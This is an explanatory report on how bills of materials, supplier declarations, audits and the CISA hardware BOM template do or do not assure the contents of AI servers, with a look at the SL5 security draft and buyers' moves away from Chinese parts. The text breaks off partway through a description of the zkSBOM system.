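# Supplier declarations and bills of materials in AI hardware supply chains

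## How component lists and supplier declarations are meant to give assurance

A bill of materials (BOM) is a list of the parts in a product. A supplier declaration is a supplier's signed statement that its goods meet a restriction, for instance that they contain no lead, or no chips from a certain company. Laws often call this a "certification" or "attestation". Governments and large buyers place many such restrictions on AI servers and chips. To check compliance, they ask for a BOM and a declaration, and sometimes send an auditor to check a sample. They seldom open the machines themselves.

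*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the bill of materials (BOM), or parts list, to First World War engineering drawings that itemised the parts of weapons, and then to the 1960s, when IBM built a system to track the millions of parts in NASA's Apollo programme and turned the flat list into a hierarchy. Manufacturers wrote these lists for their own use, to know what to order and how to put it together. Using them to assure outsiders is newer, and the US government's template for a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), a BOM written for a buyer's risk assessment, dates only from 2023.

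### What stands behind an AI server

An AI server is a computer built around AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for data centres, with stacks of fast memory in the same package. A general-purpose processor (CPU) with separate memory modules sends them work. A management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board, lets operators start, monitor and update the machine remotely, even when the main processor is off. Network cards connect the server to other servers nearby, and optical transceivers convert the electrical signals into light for the fibre. Circuit boards, power converters and cooling make up most of the rest. A ban on radios, or on chips from a named company, applies to these parts as much as to the accelerators.

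Large buyers now order whole racks. The current rack from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, is the Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA says it combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with network cards and data processing units. When NVIDIA first showed the design, Tom's Hardware reported that a single board carries two GPUs, one CPU and eight memory modules. Wccftech put the full rack at about a million components in *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems*. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis divides its priced parts list for the rack, *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, into six groups: compute modules, switching, trays, cooling, circuit boards and substrates, and power delivery.

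NVIDIA (2026) counted hundreds of partner companies contributing to this one product, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries. Of these companies, 150 are in Taiwan. NVIDIA runs no chip factories. TSMC and Samsung produce its wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory; and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test. Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others then build the complete systems.

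People in the trade use tiers to describe how far a supplier is from the buyer. Tier one sells to the buyer, tier two sells to tier one, and so on, so a company's tier depends on which company is the buyer. For a cloud company that buys from Dell, Dell is tier one, NVIDIA is tier two and TSMC is tier three. For NVIDIA, TSMC is tier one. The makers of capacitors and connectors are further down, and the smelters that produce the metal are below them. The cloud company usually has a contract with Dell but not with the suppliers beneath it.

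### From a written restriction to a signature

A useful bill of materials (BOM) has to nest, because products contain assemblies that contain other assemblies. *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), the template from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of a finished product made of one assembly, one kit and two single components. The assembly contains three components. The kit contains one component and another assembly, which holds two more. Describing the whole product takes four lists, joined by part numbers. A seller who handed over only the top list would give the buyer four lines and leave out six components, and CISA warns that the key information may be at those lower levels.

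Suppose a buyer bans chips made by a certain company. It writes the ban into its contract with the server maker, usually with a flow-down, a term that requires each supplier to impose the same restriction on its own suppliers. The server maker passes the ban to the firm that makes its boards, and that firm passes it to the maker of its voltage regulators. Near the bottom of the chain, someone at the company that buys the chips checks the purchasing records and signs the declaration.

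Each company then sends a signed declaration back up the chain, based on its own records and the declarations from the tier below. The server maker compiles the parts list, checks it for the barred maker's name, and signs for the whole machine. The buyer relies on that signature, and an auditor may later check a few suppliers or parts. The contract or the law determines how thoroughly each signer must check. The usual standard is a "reasonable inquiry", which often falls well short of an audit. If a tier-four supplier lies, the tier-one supplier can therefore pass the false information to the buyer in good faith.

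The best public record of such a chain concerns minerals. US securities rules require listed companies to ask whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where the trade may finance armed groups, and to report what they find. The rules do not forbid the minerals. For its *Form SD* (2025), which covers 2024, NVIDIA used its bills of materials to identify which suppliers to ask and requested information from 130 of them. Every relevant supplier answered. Like NVIDIA, most of these suppliers do not buy from smelters, so they had to ask their own suppliers.

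The answers yielded 246 smelters and refiners. An industry audit programme had passed 211 of these, three were being audited, and five had lost their good standing early in 2025. The remaining 27 were idle, closed, or no longer classed as smelters. Even with a 100% response rate, about one in nine entries on the list did not lead to a working smelter. NVIDIA says it offers "reasonable, not absolute, assurance". It has no direct relationship with the smelters and no independent means of finding out where their ore came from, and it warns that its information may be subject to fraud. Its general counsel could still sign the form because the rule requires an honest account of an inquiry made in good faith, which the company can give without being certain of the ore's origin.

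AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in data centre GPUs, uses an ordinary flow-down, requiring its manufacturing suppliers to pass its expectations on to their own suppliers and to monitor them. Its *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026) has a different defect, which is that some suppliers filled in the template for their whole company instead of for the parts they sell to AMD. The resulting list of 219 smelters and refiners may therefore include plants whose metal never went into an AMD product. Over-reporting is safe for the supplier, but it makes the list less useful for tracing a particular chip.

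### Who checks the declaration

A verification audit checks whether records, sites or goods support a declaration, and it matters who carries it out. Nobody outside the supplier checks a bare self-declaration. In a buyer audit, the customer's own staff examine the supplier. They know the product, but may overlook problems if they badly need the parts. In a third-party audit, an outside firm examines the supplier. It has less stake in the order, but usually works from a standard checklist and may know little about the product.

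NVIDIA's suppliers complete a self-assessment questionnaire every year. NVIDIA reviews the security of its strategic suppliers against its own requirements, with assessments or audits every one to three years depending on risk. It also expects outside auditors to visit every second year and validate the questionnaire. For fiscal year 2026, NVIDIA reported such third-party audits at 45% of its strategic suppliers, and at 93% over two years.

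Audit coverage is high, but these audits assess suppliers against an industry code of conduct, and their common findings concern working hours, wages, freely chosen employment, emergency preparedness and occupational safety. The auditors do not compare circuit boards with their parts lists, so a supplier could pass with a false BOM on file. Anyone told that a supplier "has been audited" therefore needs to know what the audit covered.

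### Restrictions on origin, content, function and destination

How far documents can settle a question also depends on the kind of restriction. Restrictions on origin concern who made a part, or where. US law, for example, presumes that goods made "wholly or in part" in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and bars their import unless the importer can rebut the presumption. CISA notes that a restriction may also apply to products handled by a barred company or in a barred place. Two capacitors from different factories can be physically alike, so the evidence is mostly provenance, meaning the record of who designed, made, packaged and handled a part, and where. Examining the part may not reveal that this record is false.

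Declarations about a component's material content are relatively easy to check, because a laboratory can measure whether lead or mercury exceeds the limit, whatever the supplier wrote. NVIDIA keeps full material disclosures, which list each substance, for its chip designs and some of its systems.

Restrictions on function limit what a part can do. For example, a buyer may forbid radios. US export controls on chips use measures such as total processing performance, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's annual report. A ceiling on the number of transistors is also a restriction on function, since regulators use the count as a stand-in for capability. An engineer can use the part number in a BOM to look up the published specification. But the specification covers only the functions the maker chose to publish, and a chip may have others that the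 maker left undocumented or switched off.

Destination differs from the others because it concerns where the finished server may go, which even a complete parts list cannot show. The declaration also goes in the opposite direction, with the customer signing a statement to the seller about its own future conduct. Export rules commonly limit both function and destination, so one sale may need a truthful specification from the maker and a truthful promise from the buyer.

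### Four claims that one signature can blur

A buyer can easily take a signed BOM to mean that the list is complete, that each entry is true, that the delivered machine matches the list, and that the listed parts behave as intended. These are separate claims, and different evidence supports each one.

It is hard to tell from the list alone whether it is complete, because the list does not show what was left out. The buyer can compare it with the design files and the seller's purchasing records, or take a sample machine apart and check that every part is listed. Requiring nested lists down to single components makes omissions harder but still possible.

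A BOM entry can also be false. A counterfeit part, one whose maker, model, age or condition someone has misrepresented, will appear on the BOM under the name printed on its case, and the assembler who entered it may believe that name. Invoices, shipping records and a visit to the named factory can support an entry about origin, and laboratory tests can support one about substances. Some entries are true but unhelpful because they name only the firm that sells a chip, which is often not the firm that fabricated it. CISA therefore recommends recording the two separately and, where needed, adding the site of assembly and testing.

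Even a complete and accurate BOM describes a product, not the individual unit a buyer receives. Manufacturers often buy the same component from two or three makers. The CISA template has a field for each supplier's share, so an entry of 0.5 means that half of the parts come from that supplier, but it doesn't show whose part is in a particular machine. Substitutions during a shortage and later repairs add to the uncertainty. Confirming what a unit contains requires evidence about that unit, obtained by opening it and reading the markings or by checking it against a platform certificate, a digitally signed record of the components in one particular machine.

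Genuine, correctly listed parts also do not necessarily behave as they should. A network card can be exactly the model on the list and still run altered firmware, the software built into the device. CISA's template has a place for the firmware's provider but does not extend to examining where the firmware came from. Supporting a claim about behaviour requires functional tests, firmware analysis or laboratory inspection. Device attestation, a cryptographic proof that the hardware itself produces, can confirm a part's identity or show which firmware it is running, but it cannot show that the firmware is free of flaws.

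### Why buyers accept paper

Cost is the most obvious reason companies don't examine every component. A rack contains a million of them, and some tests destroy the part. Companies instead look for points in the supply chain where a little checking covers many suppliers. AMD describes smelters and refiners as the "pinch point" of the minerals chain. Ore from many mines passes through a few hundred of these plants, and auditors can visit them. Advanced chips have a similar pinch point because only a small number of foundries can make them. Connectors, cables and capacitors come from far more places, so a declaration is often all a buyer will get.

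Sellers also use declarations to protect trade secrets, since a full BOM would let a competitor work out the design, the suppliers and much of the cost. NVIDIA relies on trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements to protect its technology. Outsiders pay for reconstructions such as SemiAnalysis' *GB200 & GB200A Component & Supply Chain Model*, which covers the parts, prices and suppliers of an earlier NVIDIA rack and costs $10,000 for firms without a subscription. A declaration lets the seller tell the buyer whether a product contains anything from a particular company without handing over the full list.

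Governments amend their lists of barred companies, and CISA points out that a supplier's statement of compliance helps only for a specific point in time. A buyer who accepts that statement instead of the hardware bill of materials (HBOM) gives up the ability to search the HBOM again when the rules change. Holding an HBOM does not prove compliance, however, and CISA cautions that regulators need not accept it as proof.

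A signed declaration carries weight because the signer can be held liable if it is false. A supplier that signs a false statement to a customer may have to pay for breach of contract. In the United States, a knowingly false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss. "Knowingly" in that act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a signer who deliberately avoids asking can still be liable. A signer who made a reasonable inquiry and was deceived is in a much better position. The supplier that deceived the signer may be several tiers down, in another country, and under contract only with the company directly above it, so the buyer will often have no claim against it.

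## What AI companies ask of hardware suppliers

AI companies mostly buy hardware under private contracts. The most detailed public account of what a very cautious buyer would ask for is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes how an AI company could protect its most valuable models from the best-resourced governments in the world. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The standard is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

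The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that produced the draft, took input from security staff at AI labs, chip providers, data centre operators and government specialists. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but notes that being named does not imply endorsement. The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and compliance is voluntary. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, because the group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

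### Paper controls and physical tests in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. They add little of their own on hardware suppliers. In ten of the fourteen controls on acquisition and supply chains, they tell the buyer to apply NIST SP 800-161, another government guide, on supply chain risk. In most of those ten, they add only a sentence on what to apply it to.

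Several of these controls produce paperwork. The buyer keeps an inventory of suppliers, recording what each one provides and how critical it is. NIST's wording covers only tier-one suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues extend it to all suppliers. Contracts must pass security requirements down to lower tiers, and the buyer should also look into "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". The buyer reviews suppliers continuously, using the same criteria for all of them. Under the NIST text, reviewers consider a supplier's documented processes, any foreign ownership, and its ability to assess its own suppliers. To keep out counterfeit parts, the buyer uses lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. These lists record earlier judgements about companies and don't involve testing the parts in a new delivery.

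Other controls require handling the hardware. Before accepting a delivery of AI accelerators, the buyer tests a sample to confirm that the server's main processor cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that device attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. The buyer also uses X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards. The developer's own testing must include counterfeit detection and physical inspection.

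The draft doesn't say how many units to sample, which matters a great deal against this attacker. If someone has altered a fraction p of a large delivery, and the buyer tests n units at random, the chance of picking at least one altered unit is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one altered accelerator in every thousand, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. The buyer would need to test about 3,000 to reach 95%. The test must also be able to reveal the alteration. The acceptance tests in the draft check that security features work, and a well-made backdoor could leave all of those features working. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other mechanism. They ask chip makers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design and production, but a buyer would largely have to trust that the makers had done so.

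The draft does not ask for a BOM. Its nearest requirement is that the developer's testing include "verification of component origins", and Thiergart and colleagues leave the details to SP 800-161. The supplier inventory cannot replace a BOM. It can show which company supplies a buyer's server boards, but it doesn't list the chips on those boards, so the buyer could not search it for a newly barred chip maker.

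### Limits on what a private buyer can obtain

Buyers have to raise some of the draft's requirements before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. An accelerator can keep its memory out of reach of the main processor, or encrypt its links to other accelerators, only if engineers design those features into the silicon. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to approach chip makers during the architecture phase, since the features take years to develop. A supplier can declare at delivery whether a chip has them, but by then the buyer can only accept or refuse it.

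Their example is Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation before Vera Rubin. Its memory isolation relied on a protected area in the CPU, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control its own isolation. Commercial makers also did not design against physical attacks. The draft lists whether suitable accelerators will exist in time as an open question.

AI companies also have limited access to trusted factories. The US Defense Department runs a Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits companies to make chips for sensitive government uses. Thiergart and colleagues think it could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working under a government contract. An AI lab without such a contract would have to rely on ordinary commercial suppliers or persuade the government to cooperate.

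### A ban on radios, from the contract to the delivered server

The draft divides a site into zones. Anything with network access to the protected models must be in a Red Zone, a physically hardened area with no connection to outside networks except encrypted links to other protected sites. The draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones because a server with a working radio could open a connection that the network's designers never planned.

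The ban on wireless devices appears in two places, with different wording. The building requirements permit no wireless devices. A later control requires equipment to be hardwired, "with wireless capabilities physically removed or disabled". A chip with its radio switched off in software might pass under the later wording, depending on whether "physically" applies to "disabled" as well as "removed". A supplier will prefer the looser reading, so the buyer has to settle the question in the contract.

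A strict clause might read, "No delivered item shall contain any component able to send or receive radio signals, whether or not that function is enabled." The buyer would then define a radio to include Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile network chips, as well as the easily forgotten radio tags that warehouses use to track stock. Under NIST's control on acquisition, buyers put documentation requirements and acceptance criteria in the contract. Here, those would include a BOM nested down to single components, advance notice of any substitution, and the right to open sample machines and reject the delivery. The contract also needs a flow-down, which extends the clause to the server maker's own suppliers, because the server maker buys its power supplies, network cards and cooling pumps from other companies.

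In return, the server maker might declare, "Server model A, board revision 3, contains no component with radio capability, according to BOM revision 12 and our suppliers' declarations." The revision numbers matter because the declaration no longer covers the product once the maker changes the board. This declaration is much stronger than "all wireless functions are disabled", which only describes the settings on the day of shipping. A later firmware update could enable those functions without any change to the hardware.

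Someone on the buyer's side then reads the BOM. Some entries would give a radio away at once, and others would tell the reader very little:

| BOM entry | What it tells the buyer |
|---|---|
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module | The server contains a radio. |
| Antenna | The server almost certainly contains a radio. |
| Radio-frequency amplifier or filter | A radio is likely, and the buyer should ask what the part is for. |
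| Microcontroller, with maker and part number | Nothing, until the buyer looks up the part number. |
| Bare circuit board | Nothing, although the board maker can form an antenna from the board's own copper. |
| Pump controller, bought as a finished unit | Nothing, unless the unit has its own parts list. |

The microcontroller is the hardest of these. It is a small computer on a single chip, used for jobs such as controlling a fan, and some models have a radio built in. An engineer may choose one of these models because it is cheap or already in stock, and leave the radio off. The BOM lists the microcontroller but has no separate line for the radio, because both are on the same piece of silicon. A buyer who looks up the part number will find the radio if the maker advertises it. But chip makers sometimes sell one design as two products, with a function switched off in the cheaper one, and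 the cheaper product's specification may not mention that function. In that case the BOM matches the published specification, and the server maker can sign the strict declaration in good faith even though the silicon contains a radio.

How much a disabled radio matters depends on how the maker disabled it. If a firmware setting keeps the radio off, anyone who can change the firmware may be able to turn it on. Blowing a fuse inside the chip is usually permanent. Leaving out the antenna cuts the range sharply, though a nearby receiver might still pick up a signal. A buyer who accepts disabled radios should ask which method the maker used, and for evidence that it was applied to the delivered machines.

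Inspection can fill some of the gaps. Opening a machine will show antennas, unlisted modules and boards that differ from the BOM, and an X-ray can show parts hidden inside a sealed unit. An engineer can also run the server in a shielded room and listen for transmissions, but this detects a radio only while it is in use. Finding an unused radio inside a chip takes more specialised laboratory work. The inspector also has to know what to look for. The draft's inspection control is aimed at tampering, which doesn't include a radio that the manufacturer designed in. An inspector who compared the server with a genuine reference unit would find that they matched, because both would contain the radio.

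Thiergart and colleagues also include a safeguard that does not depend on suppliers' honesty. Red Zones need radio shielding, and racks that process the protected models need their own shielded enclosures, which cut signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels. That reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, and the range covers ordinary Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Signals from a forgotten radio inside a closed rack would be very hard to receive outside it. For a buyer worried about disabled radios, this shielding is probably more useful than additional signed declarations from suppliers.

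Under the draft, the AI company's own chief security officer or site security manager gives the final sign-off by accrediting the Red Zone, whereas government facilities of this kind need official accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

### What OpenAI and Oracle publish about their requirements

AI companies' published supplier terms are much more general than the SL5 draft. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated in October 2026, applies to suppliers and their sub-tier suppliers, and follows the electronics industry's common code on labour, safety and the environment. It requires suppliers to keep accurate records, not to falsify or conceal information, and to obey the rules on restricted substances. They must also support "reasonable traceability" of minerals back to smelters and refiners, where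 the information is reasonably available.

The code's section on hardware operations covers workers' health and safety and environmental risks. Its provenance clause applies to data and requires suppliers to keep records sufficient to establish where datasets, model outputs and evaluations came from. OpenAI asks about the origin of data in more detail than about the origin of any electronic part. The code supplements each supplier's contract, and these contracts, which are not public, may well include rules on particular components or makers. OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* require a risk assessment at least once a year, covering threats to OpenAI's data and to the supplier's own systems.

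OpenAI has said more about hardware when looking for new manufacturers. In January 2026 it asked for proposals from factories in the United States in *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026). OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) asks applicants to describe their product traceability, quality standards and cybersecurity compliance, and how they would keep proprietary hardware secure. Traceability here includes manufacturing execution systems, the factory software that can record which parts and process steps went into each unit. Good records of this kind could support a declaration about a particular machine.

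For data centres, the request lists power and cooling equipment, but not servers or accelerators. The equipment includes generators, transformers, backup power supplies, chillers, coolant distribution units and cold plates. These units often have electronic controllers, so a ban on radios or on a particular chip maker would have to cover those controllers too. The request is only a way of choosing suppliers, who are to describe what their factories can do. OpenAI planned to make its selection in March 2027.

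OpenAI is also working more directly with the manufacturers that build its servers. It has an agreement with the contract manufacturer Foxconn (also known as Hon Hai), under which it expects Foxconn to make cabling, networking, cooling and power equipment in the United States. An OpenAI job notice, *Hardware Strategic Sourcing & Manufacturing Partnerships Manager*, describes a post in Singapore whose holder would select contract manufacturers and negotiate with them directly. A company that deals directly with manufacturers can write its own component rules into their contracts, while one that rents computing power from a cloud provider has to rely on whatever the provider asked for.

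Oracle's *Supply Chain Security and Assurance* briefly describes the cloud company's practice. Hardware suppliers must comply with Oracle's requirements and specifications, and Oracle asks them for advance notice of product changes so that it can assess the effects. Oracle also addresses the risk of counterfeits. The summary is too brief for an outsider to tell which makers or functions, if any, the specifications exclude.

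### Requests to leave out Chinese parts

Most of what is known about large buyers and Chinese components comes from suppliers talking to reporters, especially at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In January 2023, the Taipei Times (2023) relayed a Nikkei report that Dell planned to stop using Chinese-made chips by 2024. Dell's request to suppliers included chips from foreign-owned plants in China. Dell also asked makers of circuit boards and electronic modules to help prepare capacity in other countries, such as Vietnam.

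Nikkei reported in October 2025 that the large cloud companies were doing something similar. According to TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Moving Most Laptop and Server Production Outside China*, Microsoft had told suppliers that at least 80% of the BOM for its servers must come from outside China. It also wanted new server products made entirely outside China as early as 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface and data center production to be moved out of China* gave the trade war and Beijing's ambitions on Taiwan as the reasons. Amazon Web Services (AWS) was also moving server production, and Semafor's *Microsoft to move most of hardware manufacturing outside of China* (2025) noted that Google was trying to expand its server manufacturing in Thailand. These articles all draw on the same Nikkei report, so they amount to one piece of evidence. Molla's *Microsoft is moving most of its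 production out of China* attributes the 80% figure to a single source who spoke to Nikkei.

Buyers also seem to mean different things by a Chinese part. Dell's reported rule concerned a factory's location, regardless of who owned it. TrendForce reported that AWS considered buying less from SYE, a Chinese circuit board maker that already had plants outside China. A Chinese-owned supplier that moved production to Thailand could meet a rule about location but still fail one about ownership. A supplier asked to declare that its product contains "no Chinese components" needs to know which rule the buyer means, and the BOM must list the place of manufacture for a location rule and the maker's owner for an ownership rule.

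Microsoft's 80% target could be measured by cost or by number of parts. Suppose a server costs $100,000 to build and has 5,000 parts. The accelerators, processors and memory account for 100 parts and $85,000, and are made in Taiwan and South Korea. The other 4,900 parts are Chinese and cost $15,000. By cost, 85% of this server comes from outside China, which meets the target, but by number of parts only 2% does. Molla describes the BOM as including assembly as well as parts, which suggests a share of cost. If so, an AI server could meet the target even if all its connectors, cables and power components were Chinese. That might satisfy a buyer worried about tariffs, but it would be a poor test for one worried about sabotage, because a cheap part can do as much harm as an expensive one.

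A dispute over optical transceivers suggests why these requests leave room for exceptions. The US Federal Communications Commission wants to ban imports of new Chinese models because it fears Beijing could use them to steal data or disrupt data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cisco took their objections to the White House, and executives said that US firms could need up to a decade to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), a Reuters story. The companies behind that estimate have an interest in delay, but Chinese firms hold two-thirds of the world market, and their American competitors, Coherent and Lumentum, lack the capacity to replace them. In mid-November 2026 the measure was still moving forward, though AsiaOne reported that the administration could yet shelve it. If a cloud company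 asked suppliers today to declare that their products contain no Chinese transceivers, few could truthfully sign and still deliver the volumes it needs.

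## What a hardware bill of materials contains

A cloud company that wanted to find the Chinese transceivers in its servers would need to know who made each part and where. CISA's voluntary hardware bill of materials template, from September 2023, has fields for both. Verizon, HP and NASA chaired the working group that wrote it, and the members included Amazon, Microsoft, Dell and IBM. Qualcomm was the only member whose main business is chips. No contract manufacturer took part, although contract manufacturers hold much of the data the template calls for.

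### Use cases, format and data fields

One of the framework's three parts covers use cases. In it, the working group sorted buyers' reasons for wanting an HBOM into compliance, security and availability, and then into eight narrower purposes. Compliance includes government rules, customers' requirements and a company's own quality rules. Security covers untrusted companies and countries as well as flaws in particular products. Availability covers heavy dependence on one supplier or region, and events such as a factory shutdown.

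The part on format covers nesting and suggests a separate spreadsheet tab for each assembly. The last part defines 47 data fields. Fifteen of these record five places: the seller's headquarters, its main factory, its backup factory, the factory that makes a component, and the site that packages and tests a chip. Each place has three fields because the seller can give it as a name, as coordinates or as a country code.

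CISA also marks which purposes need each field. The main fields compare as follows for three common checks:

| Fields | Banned makers | Known vulnerabilities | Supply shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and date of the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product number, part numbers and descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names of makers, component sellers and chip packaging firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locations of their sites | Yes | No | Yes |
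| Hardware and firmware versions, link to the specification | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantity, lead time and each supplier's share | No | No | Yes |
| Process node (a chip's manufacturing generation) and date code | No | No | Yes |

Someone looking for parts from a banned maker searches the company names and locations, then uses the part numbers to find which products contain those parts. For a vulnerability, the version matters most and the factory's location is irrelevant, since a flaw may exist in firmware 4.1 but not in 4.2. CISA illustrates a shortage with the shutdown of businesses in Shenzhen under China's zero-Covid policy. A buyer would search the location fields for Shenzhen, list the products that depend on a factory there, and use the production details to estimate the effect on supply.

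Some of these choices are debatable. CISA calls for the date code only in availability checks, but a date code can also expose a counterfeit, for instance if it is later than the year the maker stopped producing the part. A seller who follows CISA's scheme closely will leave factory locations out of an HBOM written for a vulnerability check, so the buyer can't reuse that HBOM when a government bars parts from a particular country.

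### A worked example

The HBOM below covers a network card (hardware version 2.1) in an imaginary AI server. Hazel makes the card in Malaysia. The controller chip moves data between the server and the network, using the memory chip as working space and loading its firmware from the firmware chip. The transceiver plugs into the card. All the companies are fictional.

| Part | Seller | Manufacturer and place | Packaging and testing | Version |
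|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller chip AC-7 | Alder | Birch, Taiwan | Cedar, location blank | Revision B |
| Memory chip DM-16 | Dogwood | Dogwood, South Korea | Dogwood, South Korea | Revision A |
| Firmware chip EF-2 | Elm | Elm, Taiwan | Elm, Malaysia | Firmware 4.1 |
| Optical transceiver FT-8 | Fir | Fir, Thailand | Not applicable | Revision C |

Suppose the buyer wants to know whether any part comes from Grove, a barred company. Grove's name doesn't appear in the HBOM, but Elm could be a Grove subsidiary, and the template has no field for a maker's parent company. CISA gives the example of Hytera, whose video surveillance and telecommunications equipment the US government may not buy. The ban also covers equipment from Hytera's subsidiaries and affiliates, including equipment sold under the PowerTrunk brand, which a search for "Hytera" alone would miss. The HBOM also doesn't name the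 makers of the transceiver's laser, driver chips and small controller, because Hazel has supplied no separate list for that assembly.

The buyer may also want to know where the controller chip was packaged. Birch produces the silicon, but Cedar cuts it up, mounts it in a protective package and tests it. The template has a field for Cedar's site, which Hazel has left blank. If Cedar has plants in Taiwan, Malaysia and China, the buyer can't identify the location from Cedar's name alone. Alder presumably knows which plant it uses, but Hazel may never have asked. Even a completed entry could be ambiguous, because the field accepts several locations.

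The third question is what happens if Hazel uses a substitute part. If Dogwood's memory runs short, Hazel may use a chip from another maker that its engineers have already approved. The template has fields for a backup manufacturer of the finished product and for each supplier's share of a component that already has several sources, but none for approved substitutes. The buyer therefore can't tell from the HBOM which other memory chips might be in the card, or whether a barred company makes one of them. A careful buyer would ask Hazel to list every approved substitute in the same detail as the original part, and to give notice before using one.

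### Names, batches and depth

Searching an HBOM works only if everyone writes names the same way. CISA gives the example of a part that may appear as RTZ-1234-LPIGE4453, RTZ1234-LPIGE4453 or RTZ1234LPIGE4453, which a simple text search would treat as three parts. A single description can also cover many parts, and "Samsung DDR4 64GB memory" could refer to any of 21 part numbers. Company names vary too, so the packaging firm ASE may appear under its full name, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. After Cisco bought Cerent, one part had both a Cisco number and a Cerent number. Registries give companies standard identifiers, but they leave out many small and foreign component makers.

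Studies of software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components, suggest that such faults may be common. According to a review by Zhang and colleagues, Nocera and colleagues studied 186 open-source projects and found that only 7% of the SBOMs contained every field the US government considers essential. Yu and colleagues ran four SBOM generators on 7,876 projects and got inconsistent results, partly because the tools named packages differently. These tools can read a program's files, whereas a hardware maker has to assemble its list from engineering and purchasing records, so there is little reason to expect fewer errors in hardware lists.

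Parts also change between production batches. The template describes a product at the time of sale, and CISA suggests that a buyer might get a new HBOM when the version changes. But Hazel could change memory suppliers halfway through version 2.1 if the new chip fits the same position and passes the same tests. A buyer with cards from March and September would then have one HBOM for two different sets of parts. The buyer could distinguish the batches by date code or lot number, but Hazel would have to issue a separate list for each batch or card.

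CISA sets no minimum depth and leaves buyers to ensure that a list is detailed enough. Hazel knows which chips and transceivers it bought, but it has to ask Fir what is inside the transceiver, and Fir has to ask the maker of the laser. A small customer may have little power to insist, so a list can easily stop at tier one or two. That may be enough to find a known faulty chip, but not for the US law on Xinjiang, which applies to materials as well as components. CISA warns that knowing a product's manufacturer and factory may not settle a case under that law.

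Even an HBOM that lists every chip usually treats each chip as a single part. Chip designers often license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and memory interfaces, from other companies and build them into their own designs. A licensed block has no separate part number on the circuit board, and the template has no field for it. If a buyer barred a company that designs these blocks, a search of the HBOM could miss that company's work.

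Advanced chips also combine several dies, or separate pieces of silicon, in one package. In an AI accelerator, the processor dies and memory stacks may come from different companies in different countries. CISA's semiconductor example lists one factory and one process node for the whole chip. The nested format allows a seller to treat the package as an assembly and give each die its own line, but the buyer would probably have to ask for this.

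### Confidentiality and its costs

Suppliers object that a detailed HBOM reveals trade secrets and helps attackers. India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In (2025), supports HBOMs but calls the information in them highly sensitive. The evidence on attackers comes from software. *ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which even a minimal SBOM reduced the work needed to develop attacks, and 77% of the attempts succeeded in a controlled setting. An HBOM would probably help attackers most with parts that run firmware, such as Hazel's controller chip, while knowing who made a capacitor would help few of them.

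The trade-secret objection is weaker for anything a competitor can learn by buying the card and reading its chip markings. Factory sites, supplier shares and lead times are much harder to discover that way, but buyers need these details for checks on origin and shortages.

The simplest response is to restrict who may see the list. Cisco provides its SBOMs on request, marks them "proprietary and confidential" and limits further sharing. CERT-In recommends keeping a public SBOM without sensitive details and a private one for authorised readers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep an SBOM and be able to submit it to authorities, but not to publish it. Each customer who receives a copy could still leak it or keep it after the contract ends. CISA left open what rights customers should have to an HBOM and which contract terms they should use to get one.

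Third-party custody, or escrow, reduces the number of copies of the list. The supplier deposits the list with an organisation that it and the buyer both trust, and that organisation answers questions about the list or releases it under agreed conditions. SBOM Escrow, a project by researchers at Berkeley, is an example for software. A custodian holding lists from many suppliers would be an attractive target for attackers, and a buyer would have to trust its answers.

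Sorger and colleagues have built a system, zkSBOM, that lets the buyer check those answers without seeing the list. It relies on a zero-knowledge set, a cryptographic method for proving whether an item belongs to a hidden set. It works as follows:

1. The supplier sends its component list, S, to an operator, who calculates a short value c from it. This value, called a commitment, fixes the contents of the list without revealing them.
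2. The supplier repeats the calculation to check that the operator used the right list. It then signs c and enters it in a public log that accepts additions but no changes.
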